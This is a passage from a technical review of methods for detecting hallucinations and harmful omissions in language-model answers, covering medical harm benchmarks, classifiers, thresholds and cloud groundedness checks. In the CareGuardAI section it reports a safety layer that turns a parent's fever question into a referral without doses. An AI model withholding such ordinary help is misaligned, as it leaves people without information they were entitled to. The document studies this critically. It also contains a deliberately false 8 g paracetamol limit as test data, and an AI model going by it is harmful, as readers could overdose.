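Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the potential harm of following a model's medical advice. They started from real requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect the patients. The result was 100 cases in ten specialties, each with ten variants. For each case they listed things a doctor might do, such as order a test or start a drug. Three doctors then rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9:

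| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Doing this could cause severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain |
| 7, 8, 9 | Failing to do this could cause mild, moderate or severe harm |

The scale covers omissions as well as bad recommendations. A judge model compares the advice with the list of actions, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. An error counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe.

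In the July 2026 version of the study, the team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

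The study may overestimate the share of omissions. The judge model often counts an action as missing when the advice implies it without stating it, and many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the task. The figures also describe harm that could occur if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not injuries to real patients. Even so, the finding agrees with the high number of major omissions in Asgari and colleagues' notes, and a detector that only checks claims would find none of these omissions.

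Such a detector can miss bad recommendations too. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the dose as a slower infusion, with drugs to reduce the reaction. That plan is advice rather than a statement of fact, so a claim splitter such as Claimify might discard it before it is checked.

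*IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. Scores can differ widely between models on the same question. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4, Llama 4 scored 2, and the other four models scored 1.

Doctors' ratings are slow to collect. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) replaces the doctors with a jury of language models that rate answers on seven kinds of harm. These include economic harm, which Wu and colleagues told their raters to ignore.

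### OpenAI's major and minor errors

Outside medicine, severity scales tend to be simpler. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used a judge model with web access to check answers to typical ChatGPT prompts for major and minor factual errors.

| Comparison | Reduction in share of claims with any error | Reduction in answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main vs GPT-4o | 26% | 44% |
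| gpt-5-thinking vs o3 | 65% | 78% |

The two columns count different things, so comparing them doesn't prove that major errors fell faster than minor ones. The discussion of these results also doesn't define "major", which could mean central to the answer or harmful to someone who believes it.

### CareGuardAI

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a system that scores falsity and clinical danger separately before a patient sees the answer.

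1. A small language model sorts the patient's question into one of six risk categories. If important details are missing, it asks multiple-choice questions about matters such as pregnancy, age and the severity of symptoms.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes an answer under instructions that depend on the category and the patient's situation, for example not to recommend a drug.
3. Two judge models score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for hallucination risk. The hallucination score covers both false or unsupported statements and faulty reasoning, and takes whichever is worse.
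4. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini rewrites it up to three times, and the system blocks it if it still fails.

The whole process takes 13.8 seconds on average.

Separate scores for hallucination and clinical risk are useful because the two can differ. An invented biological explanation of migraines scored 3 for hallucination but only 2 for clinical risk. In its unguided answer about aspirin in pregnancy, GPT-4o-mini wrote that doctors sometimes recommend low doses but usually advise against regular or high doses. Nasarian and colleagues describe this answer as "conditionally correct", but the system scored it 4 for clinical risk because it discussed the drug without information about the patient's circumstances.

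The hallucination judge had an AUROC of 0.77 on 200 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a constructed false one. It reliably caught obvious fabrications but was weaker on plausible errors that, like the 8 g limit, fit the surrounding text.

On the same 200 questions, 99.5% of the full system's answers met both limits, compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini alone. However, these figures come from the system's own scores, and its judge ranks nearly a quarter of pairs wrongly, so they can't establish that almost every released answer is true.

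Nasarian and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can be too cautious and refer low-risk questions to a doctor. In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a temperature of 101°F. The first draft gives doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and both judges score it 4. The released answer recommends seeing a professional and says the right medicine depends on age and weight. It omits doses and the symptoms that would make the fever an emergency. Neither score is designed to penalise such omissions, although omissions caused most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study.

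### A threshold based on costs

CareGuardAI applies the same two limits to every answer. A more flexible rule, based on expected harm, would set the threshold according to how much harm a mistake would cause.

Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong. If the system passes the claim, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_miss. If it flags the claim, it risks a false alarm, which wastes a reviewer's time or deprives the user of a good answer. The expected cost of that is (1 − p) × C_false-alarm. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is cheaper when

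p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false-alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_false-alarm / (C_false-alarm + C_miss)

If missing a false claim is as harmful as flagging a true one, the system should flag claims that are more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should flag claims that are more than 1% likely to be wrong, since 1 / (1 + 99) = 1%. On a support score that gives the probability that a claim is correct, this means flagging anything below 0.99. A default threshold of 0.5, as in NVIDIA's example configuration, is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

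The expected harm from missing a false claim is the probability that someone acts on it times the severity. In the paracetamol table, this is 5 for the dose limit, 36 for the dosing schedule and 0.01 for the date. If a false alarm does 0.05 of harm on the same scale, the system should flag the dose limit when it is more than about 1% likely to be wrong, the schedule above about 0.14% and the date only above 83%. With the probabilities in the table, it would correctly flag the dose limit and pass the schedule and the date.

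The dosing schedule passes only because the detector gives it a 99.9% probability of being correct. A detector that never gave a probability above 99% would have to flag every dosing schedule, including the correct ones. Very low thresholds therefore need a detector that is very good at telling correct claims from wrong ones. False alarms are a particular problem when few claims are wrong.

### Calibration

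The formula also assumes that the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 1% of the claims it rates as 1% likely to be wrong are actually wrong. If 10% of those claims are wrong, the developer is accepting ten times as much risk as intended.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still be poorly calibrated. Dividing every estimated probability of error by ten, for example, would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the threshold useless.

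Many scores were never meant to match an error rate. CareGuardAI's scores from 1 to 5 are not probabilities. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the classifier's score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its verdict. A developer can apply a threshold to this score, but it measures how likely the model is to produce that word, which may not match how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right.

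A developer can improve calibration by having people label the claims in a sample of real output, then grouping the claims by score and replacing each score with the share of wrong claims in its group. This takes many labels when the threshold is low. If 1% of the claims in a group are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no wrong claims 37% of the time. The correction can also stop working when the chatbot's model or its users' questions change, because the share of wrong claims at each score may change.

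### When nobody knows the severity

A more basic objection is that developers rarely know the severity in advance. Wu and colleagues call harm "notoriously difficult to quantify" and describe ratings of severe harm as inherently noisy, even though the doctors who rated it had a detailed description of each patient. They gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these numbers kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights are not evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

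A detector for a chatbot usually has much less information. Whether 4 g of paracetamol a day is safe depends on the user's weight and liver health, and the user may not have mentioned either. CareGuardAI's screening questions can recover some of this context, but they lengthen the conversation and can't cover everything that matters.

Rough estimates may be enough for many decisions. If a missed error does half as much harm as the developer thought, the ideal threshold moves only from 1% to about 2%. A developer can therefore sort topics into a few levels of severity, with strict thresholds for doses and emergency symptoms and loose ones for history and trivia. This should work fairly well for a pharmacy, where the dangerous topics are known. It is riskier for a general chatbot, because putting a claim in the wrong group can move the threshold from 1% to 83%. A rule that treats dates as trivia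 would work for the year paracetamol went on sale, but not for the expiry date of a medicine or the day of an election.

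## Classifiers that compare a claim with a document

Many detectors apply a threshold to a support score from a classifier that takes the source document and the claim together as input. This kind of classifier grew out of natural language inference, a task researchers studied well before chatbots became common.

### From natural language inference to fact-checking

In natural language inference, a program reads two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral. For example, the premise "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane" entails that the person is outdoors and contradicts the hypothesis that the person is in a diner ordering an omelette. The hypothesis that the person is training for a competition is neutral because the premise neither entails nor contradicts it.

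To use this for fact-checking, a developer makes the source document the premise and the claim the hypothesis, and usually merges the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into "unsupported", as Lei and colleagues did.

In late 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, released a detector of this kind called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). Vectara trained a small language model on inference data, then on pairs of texts labelled for factual consistency. HHEM scores how well one text supports another, from 0 to 1. When the document is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", it gives the claim "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" only 0.003, although the two sentences contain the same words. But when the document is "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink", it gives the claim "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" 0.61, which passes at a threshold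 of 0.5 even though the drink may not have been alcoholic.

The first HHEM could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, counting both the document and the claim. Inference datasets also contain few examples as complicated as the sentences chatbots write.

### How MiniCheck learned to check every fact

*MiniCheck* illustrates the problem with a discussion of airline delays. One speaker says that airlines blame the weather and labour problems, which they can't control. Another accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A language model summarised this as airlines blaming both, "but experts disagree". Most of the sentence is right, but nobody disagreed about the weather. To detect the error, a classifier has to check each fact separately and combine remarks from different parts of the conversation.

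Collecting enough real errors to train a classifier would be slow, so the researchers had GPT-4 create examples. One of their two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote, such as "The daily limit is 4 g, and the tablets don't need a prescription."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its two facts.
2. GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the limit, these could be "Adults may take eight tablets in 24 hours" and "Each tablet contains 500 mg".
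3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all four sentences in its own words but doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, for instance the one about the tablets' strength. It also checks that the 4 g limit no longer follows from the remaining information. This document is a near miss, because it supports everything in the claim except one fact.
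5. A program combines the facts into shorter claims and labels each one against every document. The near-miss document still supports the claim about prescriptions, but not the limit or the full claim.

A classifier can't learn these labels by comparing topics or vocabulary, because the two documents are nearly identical. It also can't label a claim as supported just because most of it is right, since one missing fact changes the label.

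The other method starts from real documents, so that the training data is closer to what the classifier will process in use. A program cuts a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The program then deletes sentences from each part one at a time and records which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. It also compares each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes support it in different words.

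The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing inference dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong, and trained several small models. The best has 770 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### LLM-AggreFact and its current leaders

To test MiniCheck, the researchers combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. In each dataset, people had labelled whether a document supported each claim. Nearly all the claims are real model output, but one dataset consists of sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia. The benchmark score is the average of the datasets' balanced accuracies, so small datasets count as much as large ones.

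| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking about 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore, an earlier classifier | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck's base model, trained only on ANLI | 61.4% | $0.24 |

MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The same base model did 13 points worse when trained only on ordinary inference examples (last row), which shows how much the training data mattered. Other teams have since tried different data. For example, *FactCG* uses knowledge graphs to create its examples, according to *InFi-Check* (2026).

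The benchmark now has eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims, because its maintainers added RAGTruth, a collection of real answers in which people marked the errors. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the public ranking as of 15 November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% |
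| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% |

All five are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The top three have 27 billion parameters each, 35 times as many as MiniCheck.

GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial system, checks each claim with two decision models, and also with a large general model unless both classify the claim as supported with high confidence. It scored 79.51%, compared with 79.45% for nimble-v4-max before rounding. That difference is far too small to matter, because the margin of error on GauntletScore's result is about one point either way. The order of the top five may not mean much either.

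Progress on the benchmark has been slow. A 7-billion-parameter successor to MiniCheck once led it with a score of 77.4%, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, the leading systems still score 59% to 61%, not far above chance.

### Other designs

Later versions of HHEM can read much longer documents. The free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only about 110 million parameters, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with the paid version, HHEM-2.3, on summaries from RAGTruth. The paid version caught at least 76% of the faulty summaries at every document length, while the free version never caught more than 38%. Vectara sells the paid version, so it has an interest in this result, but developers who use the free version should still take it seriously because the company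 is reporting a weakness in its own software.

LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a classifier trained on RAGTruth's human annotations to mark the unsupported words in an answer. It reads the source document, the question and the answer, then estimates how likely each token of the answer is to be unsupported. It joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a highlighted phrase. In one RAGTruth example, an answer says that the third quartile separates the "highest 75%" of the data, but the source says the lowest 75%. A perfect detector of this kind would highlight only "highest 75%", showing the reader what to correct.

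Finding the exact words at fault is harder than finding the faulty answers. LettuceDetect's F1 was 0.79 for whole answers but 0.59 for the marked text. The larger of its two versions has 396 million parameters, and the detector can process 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a similar detector built into software that runs language models. That detector takes about an eighth of a second for a source of 4,000 tokens and about a third of a second for 16,000.

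Guardian models combine content safety and fact-checking. IBM's Granite Guardian checks for violence, sexual content, social bias and attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. It can also check whether an answer is grounded and whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question. The relevance check addresses a gap in ordinary groundedness detectors, which would approve an answer giving an adult dose for a six-year-old if the leaflet contained that dose. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an independent test of guardian models. Anulum's *Benchmarks* lists a score of 76.5% for version 3.3 on LLM-AggreFact. Having both kinds of check in one model is convenient, but the model still doesn't measure how severe an error is.

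ORION, from the software company Deepchecks, adds a search step so that a classifier with a 512-token limit can handle long documents. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *ORION Grounded in Context*, describe how it works:

1. A program splits the answer into claims of at most 60 tokens, and a small classifier discards greetings, titles and other text with nothing to check.
2. The program splits the source document into chunks and retrieves the ones most relevant to each claim.
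3. An inference model estimates the probability that the retrieved text entails the claim.
4. The system combines the results into one score, giving more weight to unsupported claims.

ORION's F1 on RAGTruth was 0.83, higher than LettuceDetect's 0.79, although Deepchecks didn't train ORION on that dataset. The version with this score uses a private inference model and other unpublished improvements, and a version built from public components scored 0.72. ORION was also much weaker on text generated from structured records, such as business listings, than on answers to questions (0.72 compared with 0.90). Gerner and colleagues suggest that formatted data is hard to split into sensible chunks.

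A judge model needs instructions but no special training. In Do Rosario and Atef (2026), *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, the instructions are to use only the supplied evidence and to reject a claim if any important part is missing, contradicted, exaggerated or wrong about a number or date. The developer can change the rules by editing the instructions, whereas changing a trained classifier's rules usually means collecting new examples.

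### Combining the scores

A detector often has several passages to compare with each claim. MiniCheck scores the claim against each one and keeps the highest score:

claim support = maximum of the scores over all passages

This makes sense because one passage is enough to establish a claim. The paragraph on storing paracetamol doesn't support the dose limit, but that is no reason to doubt the limit.

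The maximum misses support that is spread over two passages, such as the number of tablets in one and their strength in another. It also ignores contradictions, so if the pharmacy forgets to delete an old leaflet, a claim supported by that leaflet can pass even if the new one contradicts it. Each extra passage also adds a chance of error. If a classifier wrongly finds support for a false claim in 2% of passages, and the errors are independent, the claim will pass 33% of the time when there are 20 passages.

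The system then has to combine the claims into one score for the answer, usually with one of two formulas:

answer support = mean of the claim scores

answer support = minimum of the claim scores

Suppose an answer about paracetamol contains ten claims. Nine are correct and score 0.97 each, while the tenth wrongly gives a limit of 8 g and scores 0.05. The mean is (9 × 0.97 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.88, so the answer passes at a threshold of 0.5. If the system uses the minimum score instead, 0.05, it flags the answer. The mean would miss the error even in a two-claim answer, because one correct claim and the 8 g claim average 0.51.

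The mean measures how much of an answer has support, which is useful for comparing two chatbots. The minimum shows whether anything in the answer lacks support, which matters more to someone about to take the tablets, but false alarms accumulate in long answers. As a compromise, ORION gives unsupported claims extra weight, and Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which would give 0.34 here and flag the answer.

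For dangerous topics, it's better to compare each claim's score with a threshold suited to the claim's severity, and flag the answer if any claim fails, instead of averaging the scores.

A classifier that reads several sentences at once can also, in effect, average over them. One dataset in LLM-AggreFact treats each multi-sentence summary of a news article as a single claim. Of its 558 summaries, 57 are unsupported, often because of one wrong detail. One of GauntletScore's decision models caught only 21 of these when it read each summary whole, while the full system, which also checks the parts, caught 33. But on five of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets, the decision model alone had higher balanced accuracy, because the full system rejected more supported claims. On a set of Wikipedia sentences, the full system accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the decision model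 alone, partly because the full system rejected fair paraphrases and claims with a trivial detail missing.

### Small classifiers or large judges

Supporters of small trained classifiers argue first that they cost less to run. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* points out that a long answer needs many checks, so verifying it with GPT-4 could cost more than ten times as much as writing it. Speed also matters when a customer is waiting. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that its classifier takes 0.6 seconds on a 4,096-token source, compared with up to 35 seconds for a method that used GPT-4 as the judge. That comparison dates from 2024 and exaggerates the gap for a judge that answers with one word, because the GPT-4 method involved more than a single question to the judge.

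Small detectors can also protect privacy, because they can run on a company's own computers. Customers tell a pharmacy's chatbot about their illnesses, and a pharmacy that rents a judge model through an API has to send those messages to another company. LettuceDetect is free to download, and Bespoke Labs says its 7-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop. Large open models can also run privately, but they need far more expensive hardware. A small detector rented through an API doesn't have this advantage, since the messages still go to another company.

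Vectara adds that a judge model may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer if the two are similar. This is a reasonable worry, but it also applies to some small classifiers. MiniCheck was trained on documents that GPT-4 wrote and labels that GPT-4 helped assign, so it may repeat some of GPT-4's mistakes. Vectara later built its own judge model, FaithJudge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* attributes the change to limitations in existing detectors.

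The best recent comparison of accuracy is by Do Rosario and Atef, who used 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to test Jev, one of the decision models near the top of the ranking, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a large general model. Jev is cheap and specialised, but its size is not public.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims passed | 46 of 198 (23%) | 28 of 198 (14%) |
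| Supported claims flagged | 54 of 297 (18%) | 79 of 297 (27%) |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The two are practically tied on balanced accuracy, although the sample is small enough that either could be several points better. Astra costs 187 times as much, and letting it reason for longer barely changed its score. It let through 18 fewer unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 25 more supported ones.

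Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern on a sample of 2,992 claims. Their large general model caught 80% of the unsupported claims, while the two decision models caught 67% and 68%. The large model also accepted fewer of the supported claims, 80% compared with about 89% for the decision models. They don't name the three models, so their evidence may not be entirely independent.

The value of the stricter judge depends on the share of claims that are unsupported and on the harm from a miss. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, where 40% of the claims are unsupported, Astra avoids one miss for every 1.4 extra false alarms and costs about 24 cents more in fees per miss avoided. That is well worth it if the claims are about doses. If only 1% of claims were unsupported, the same error rates would mean about 92 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. This might still be acceptable for a lethal dose,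 but not for most other claims.

Jev returns a probability, so a developer can also make it stricter. When the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts, about 35% of the total, Jev passed 2% of the unsupported claims among them. The Astra service doesn't provide probabilities, so its users can't adjust a threshold. But Jev's probabilities are not well calibrated. Of the claims it rated about 5% likely to be supported, 29% actually were.

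Some systems use both kinds of detector to save money. Do Rosario and Atef simulated one that accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the remaining claims to Astra. It scored 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, but sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well. Jev's confidence was therefore little help in choosing which claims to recheck.

Agreement between two cheap models may be a better guide. In GauntletScore, the two decision models settled 20% of the claims by confidently agreeing that the claims were supported, and 98.7% of those decisions were right. That is good enough for most facts, but the 1.3% error rate is above the 1% risk that a developer should tolerate if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. A pharmacy could instead send every claim about a dose to the large judge and the rest to a cheap classifier.

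### Matching and arithmetic

Some checks need no neural network. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (July 2026) tested a simple detector. It searches the source document for exact and approximate matches to the answer's details and checks that related numbers add up. The detector is one layer of a larger design called HALO. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses.

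The full design gives each extracted value a weighted score. In their example, an insurance document has a total of €1,234.56, and a language model copies it correctly. The value appears in the source (0.30), stands next to the label "Total Due" (0.40), is formatted as an amount of money (0.15) and is within a plausible range (0.15), so it scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the value passes only the format and range checks, and the score falls to 0.30. The items in the document also no longer add up to the total. A language model could easily overlook such a small change.

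The results on RAGTruth were much weaker. The detector tested, a simplified version of the company's product, had an F1 of 0.556 and an AUROC of 0.640 on 2,700 real answers. About 35% of those answers contain errors, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.52. Two inexpensive judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, had AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.843 on the same answers. Averaging either judge's score with the matching score made the ranking slightly worse.

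Matching had an F1 of 0.776 on text generated from structured records, where Răduță and colleagues designed it to be strong and argue that it is. Flagging every answer would give 0.78, because their figures imply that about 64% of those answers contain errors. Matching's AUROC of 0.667 shows that it carries a little information about these answers.

The method can reject a correct claim because the claim may use different words or numbers from its source. The paracetamol leaflet gives a limit of eight 500 mg tablets, so a search for "8 g" would rightly fail, but so would a search for the correct "4 g" unless the program multiplied the number of tablets by the dose. GauntletScore's rule for comparing the numbers in a claim with those in the source had a similar problem. When that rule decided the verdict, it caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Matching therefore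 works better for values that a model should copy exactly, such as an invoice total or a policy number, than for ordinary sentences.

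## The checking services sold by cloud and AI companies

A developer who doesn't want to train or host a classifier can rent a detector or build on a vendor's toolkit. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell groundedness checks on their cloud platforms, although Microsoft labels its check a preview, so it may change before the final release. OpenAI and NVIDIA offer toolkits that send the generated text to a language model for checking. All of these checks compare an answer with documents that the customer supplies, so they can't detect errors in the documents themselves.

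### Google's check grounding

Google's check is part of a product now called Agent Search. A customer sends an answer and up to 200 passages of up to 10,000 characters each. Google Cloud calls these passages "facts", whether or not they are true. Google recommends splitting a long document into smaller passages and labelling each one, for example with its title or author.

A request to check the pharmacy chatbot's answer, with its false limit of 8 g, could look like this.

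```
{
  "answerCandidate": "Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every 4 to 6 hours. Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours. Paracetamol has been on sale in Britain since 1956.",
  "facts": [
    {
      "factText": "Adults: one or two 500 mg tablets every 4 to 6 hours. No more than 8 tablets in 24 hours.",
      "attributes": {"section": "Dose"}
    },
    {
      "factText": "Do not take with other products that contain paracetamol.",
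      "attributes": {"section": "Warnings"}
    }
  ],
  "groundingSpec": {
    "citationThreshold": "0.6",
    "enableClaimLevelScore": true
  }
}
```

The response below follows the layout of Google's examples. The scores are illustrative and did not come from the service.

```
Support score: 0.36

Cited chunks
  [0] From fact 0: Adults: one or two 500 mg tablets every
      4 to 6 hours. No more than 8 tablets in 24 hours.

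Claims and citations
  0. Adults can take one or two 500 mg tablets every 4 to 6 hours.
     Grounding check required: true   Citations: [0]   Score: 0.97
  1. Do not exceed 8 g in 24 hours.
     Grounding check required: true   Citations: []    Score: 0.06
  2. Paracetamol has been on sale in Britain since 1956.
     Grounding check required: true   Citations: []    Score: 0.04
```

The response doesn't show that the second sentence is dangerous and the third harmless. It also doesn't mention the missing warning about other products, even though that warning was in the request.

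The overall support score is roughly the share of claims that the passages support. In one of Google's examples, the answer is that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The first sentence is right and the second is half right, which counts as unsupported, and the answer scores 0.54. A long answer can score well even if it contains a lethal dose, so a pharmacy should use the scores for individual claims, which Google provides only if the developer requests them.

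The citation threshold, 0.6 by default, controls how strong the support must be before the service cites a passage. Raising it produces fewer but stronger citations. The threshold doesn't block anything, so the developer has to write the rule for withholding an answer.

The citations also need checking. In another of Google's examples, the sentence giving 1997 as the film's release year cites a passage that doesn't mention 1997, although the other passage does. This may only be a mistake in the documentation.

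Google gives a response time of under 500 milliseconds but no accuracy figure.

### Microsoft's groundedness detection

Microsoft's check is part of a service called Azure AI Content Safety in the documentation and Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane on the support forum, which lists the service's former name as Azure Content Moderator. Microsoft announced the check in March 2024 and still labelled it a preview in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, each new preview version can start a 90-day countdown to the end of the previous one, so customers may have to update their software at short notice.

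A request can contain up to 7,500 characters of generated text and 55,000 characters of source documents. The customer also chooses a domain (medical or generic) and a task (question answering or summarisation), which adjust the detector's sensitivity. The defaults are generic and summarisation, so a pharmacy would need to change both for its chatbot. The check officially supports only English but doesn't reject text in other languages, so a customer could use it on Spanish answers without noticing that Spanish is unsupported.

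The detector is a language model that Microsoft trained for natural language inference. The faster of its two modes returns a yes-or-no verdict, the unsupported passages and `ungroundedPercentage`, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the share of the text that is unsupported. Because this number isn't the probability of an error, a developer can't use it to set a stricter threshold for doses than for dates.

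The slower mode also explains each flag. Microsoft's *Quickstart* requires customers to supply their own deployment of one of two 2024 versions of GPT-4o for this, and warns of longer processing and extra fees. In its example, the source says a bank employee earns 10 an hour, and the generated answer is 12. The check flags the answer but explains that the source is "neutral" because it doesn't mention 12, though most people would call this a contradiction. The flag is correct, but a developer shouldn't rely on these explanations to separate contradictions from harmless additions. An optional correction feature that rewrites unsupported text also needs GPT-4o.

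The stated length limit may not be reliable either. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported that the check worked on 750 characters but at 751 returned "false", meaning it found no problem. It returned an error only above 7,500 characters. Microsoft's support staff confirmed the bug in April 2025 and gave no date for a fix. Customers can test for the bug by adding a known error to a long answer.

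Customers can call the check directly or switch it on in Foundry Guardrails, which applies safety checks to a model's traffic automatically. Content Safety does the detection, and Guardrails controls when it runs and what happens with the result, according to Microsoft support staff's reply to a customer's question, *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety* (Jonathan, 2026).

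In Foundry, Microsoft supports running the groundedness check automatically on models but not on agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. If a developer assigns a guardrail with this check to an agent, the check doesn't run. It also works only when the model streams its answer, displaying the text as it writes, and the developer has to mark which parts of the prompt are source documents. Microsoft estimates that guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they scan text, but gives no separate figure for groundedness.

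### Amazon's contextual grounding check

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails includes a check that returns separate scores for grounding and relevance. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* illustrates the difference with a source that names the capitals of the UK and Japan. When a user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" scores low on grounding. "The capital of UK is London" is true and grounded but scores low on relevance.

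The relevance score could catch an adult dose given for a six-year-old, but the service processes an answer in chunks and treats the whole answer as relevant if any chunk is. An answer with the adult dose could therefore pass if another chunk is relevant.

Customers set a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score and choose whether the service blocks answers that score below it or only reports them. AWS doesn't present the scores as probabilities.

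The service has two tiers, which can score the same answer differently:

- **Classic**, the default, supports summarising, paraphrasing and question answering in English, French and Spanish. It lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, even a reasonable inference. It might therefore penalise the correct limit of 4 g, which a reader has to calculate from the leaflet.
- **Standard** also supports conversation and reasoning, and scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently. It covers the same languages as Amazon's Standard content filters. AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7 for conversational uses.

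The Standard tier requires a setting that lets AWS process requests in other regions, which may matter to a pharmacy with rules about where it can send health data. If a developer edits a guardrail without specifying the Standard tier again, the service returns to Classic, and thresholds chosen for Standard may no longer suit the scores.

A request to the AWS service can include up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 for the question and 5,000 for the answer. When the model streams its answer, the user may read all of an irrelevant response before the service marks it. AWS gives no figures for the service's accuracy or speed. The company's other product for catching factual errors, Automated Reasoning checks, compares answers with rules written in logic.

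### OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI's Guardrails library can check generated text against the developer's own files. The developer first uploads the files to a searchable collection called a vector store. A judge model then searches them for evidence and flags claims that the files contradict or don't support.

OpenAI's hallucination check returns a flag and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Its documentation, *Hallucination Detection*, recommends starting with a threshold of 0.7. The score measures confidence that the text is wrong, so raising the threshold makes the check more lenient, whereas raising it in Amazon's check makes that check stricter. A developer who switches from Amazon's check to OpenAI's and still raises the threshold for dangerous topics would let more errors through.

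By default, the response doesn't identify the wrong statement. Developers can ask for a list of supported and unsupported statements with an explanation, but OpenAI recommends turning this option off in finished products because the extra output costs more and takes longer. Turning it off cut the median response time by 40% on average.

OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 of the companies' financial filings as evidence. Half the statements were wrong. The table gives precision at the threshold where the check catches 95% of the wrong statements.

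| Judge model | AUROC | Precision at 95% sensitivity | Median time | Slowest 5% take at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.934 | 77% | 23 seconds | 59 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.876 | 79% | 7 seconds | 43 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.870 | 79% | 7 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 0.854 | 67% | 34 seconds | 526 seconds |

GPT-5 was the slowest and least accurate of the four judges, so a larger model did not give better results here. Even with the fastest models, a customer would wait several seconds. All four are well behind OpenAI's current models, so the results may not apply to a newer judge.

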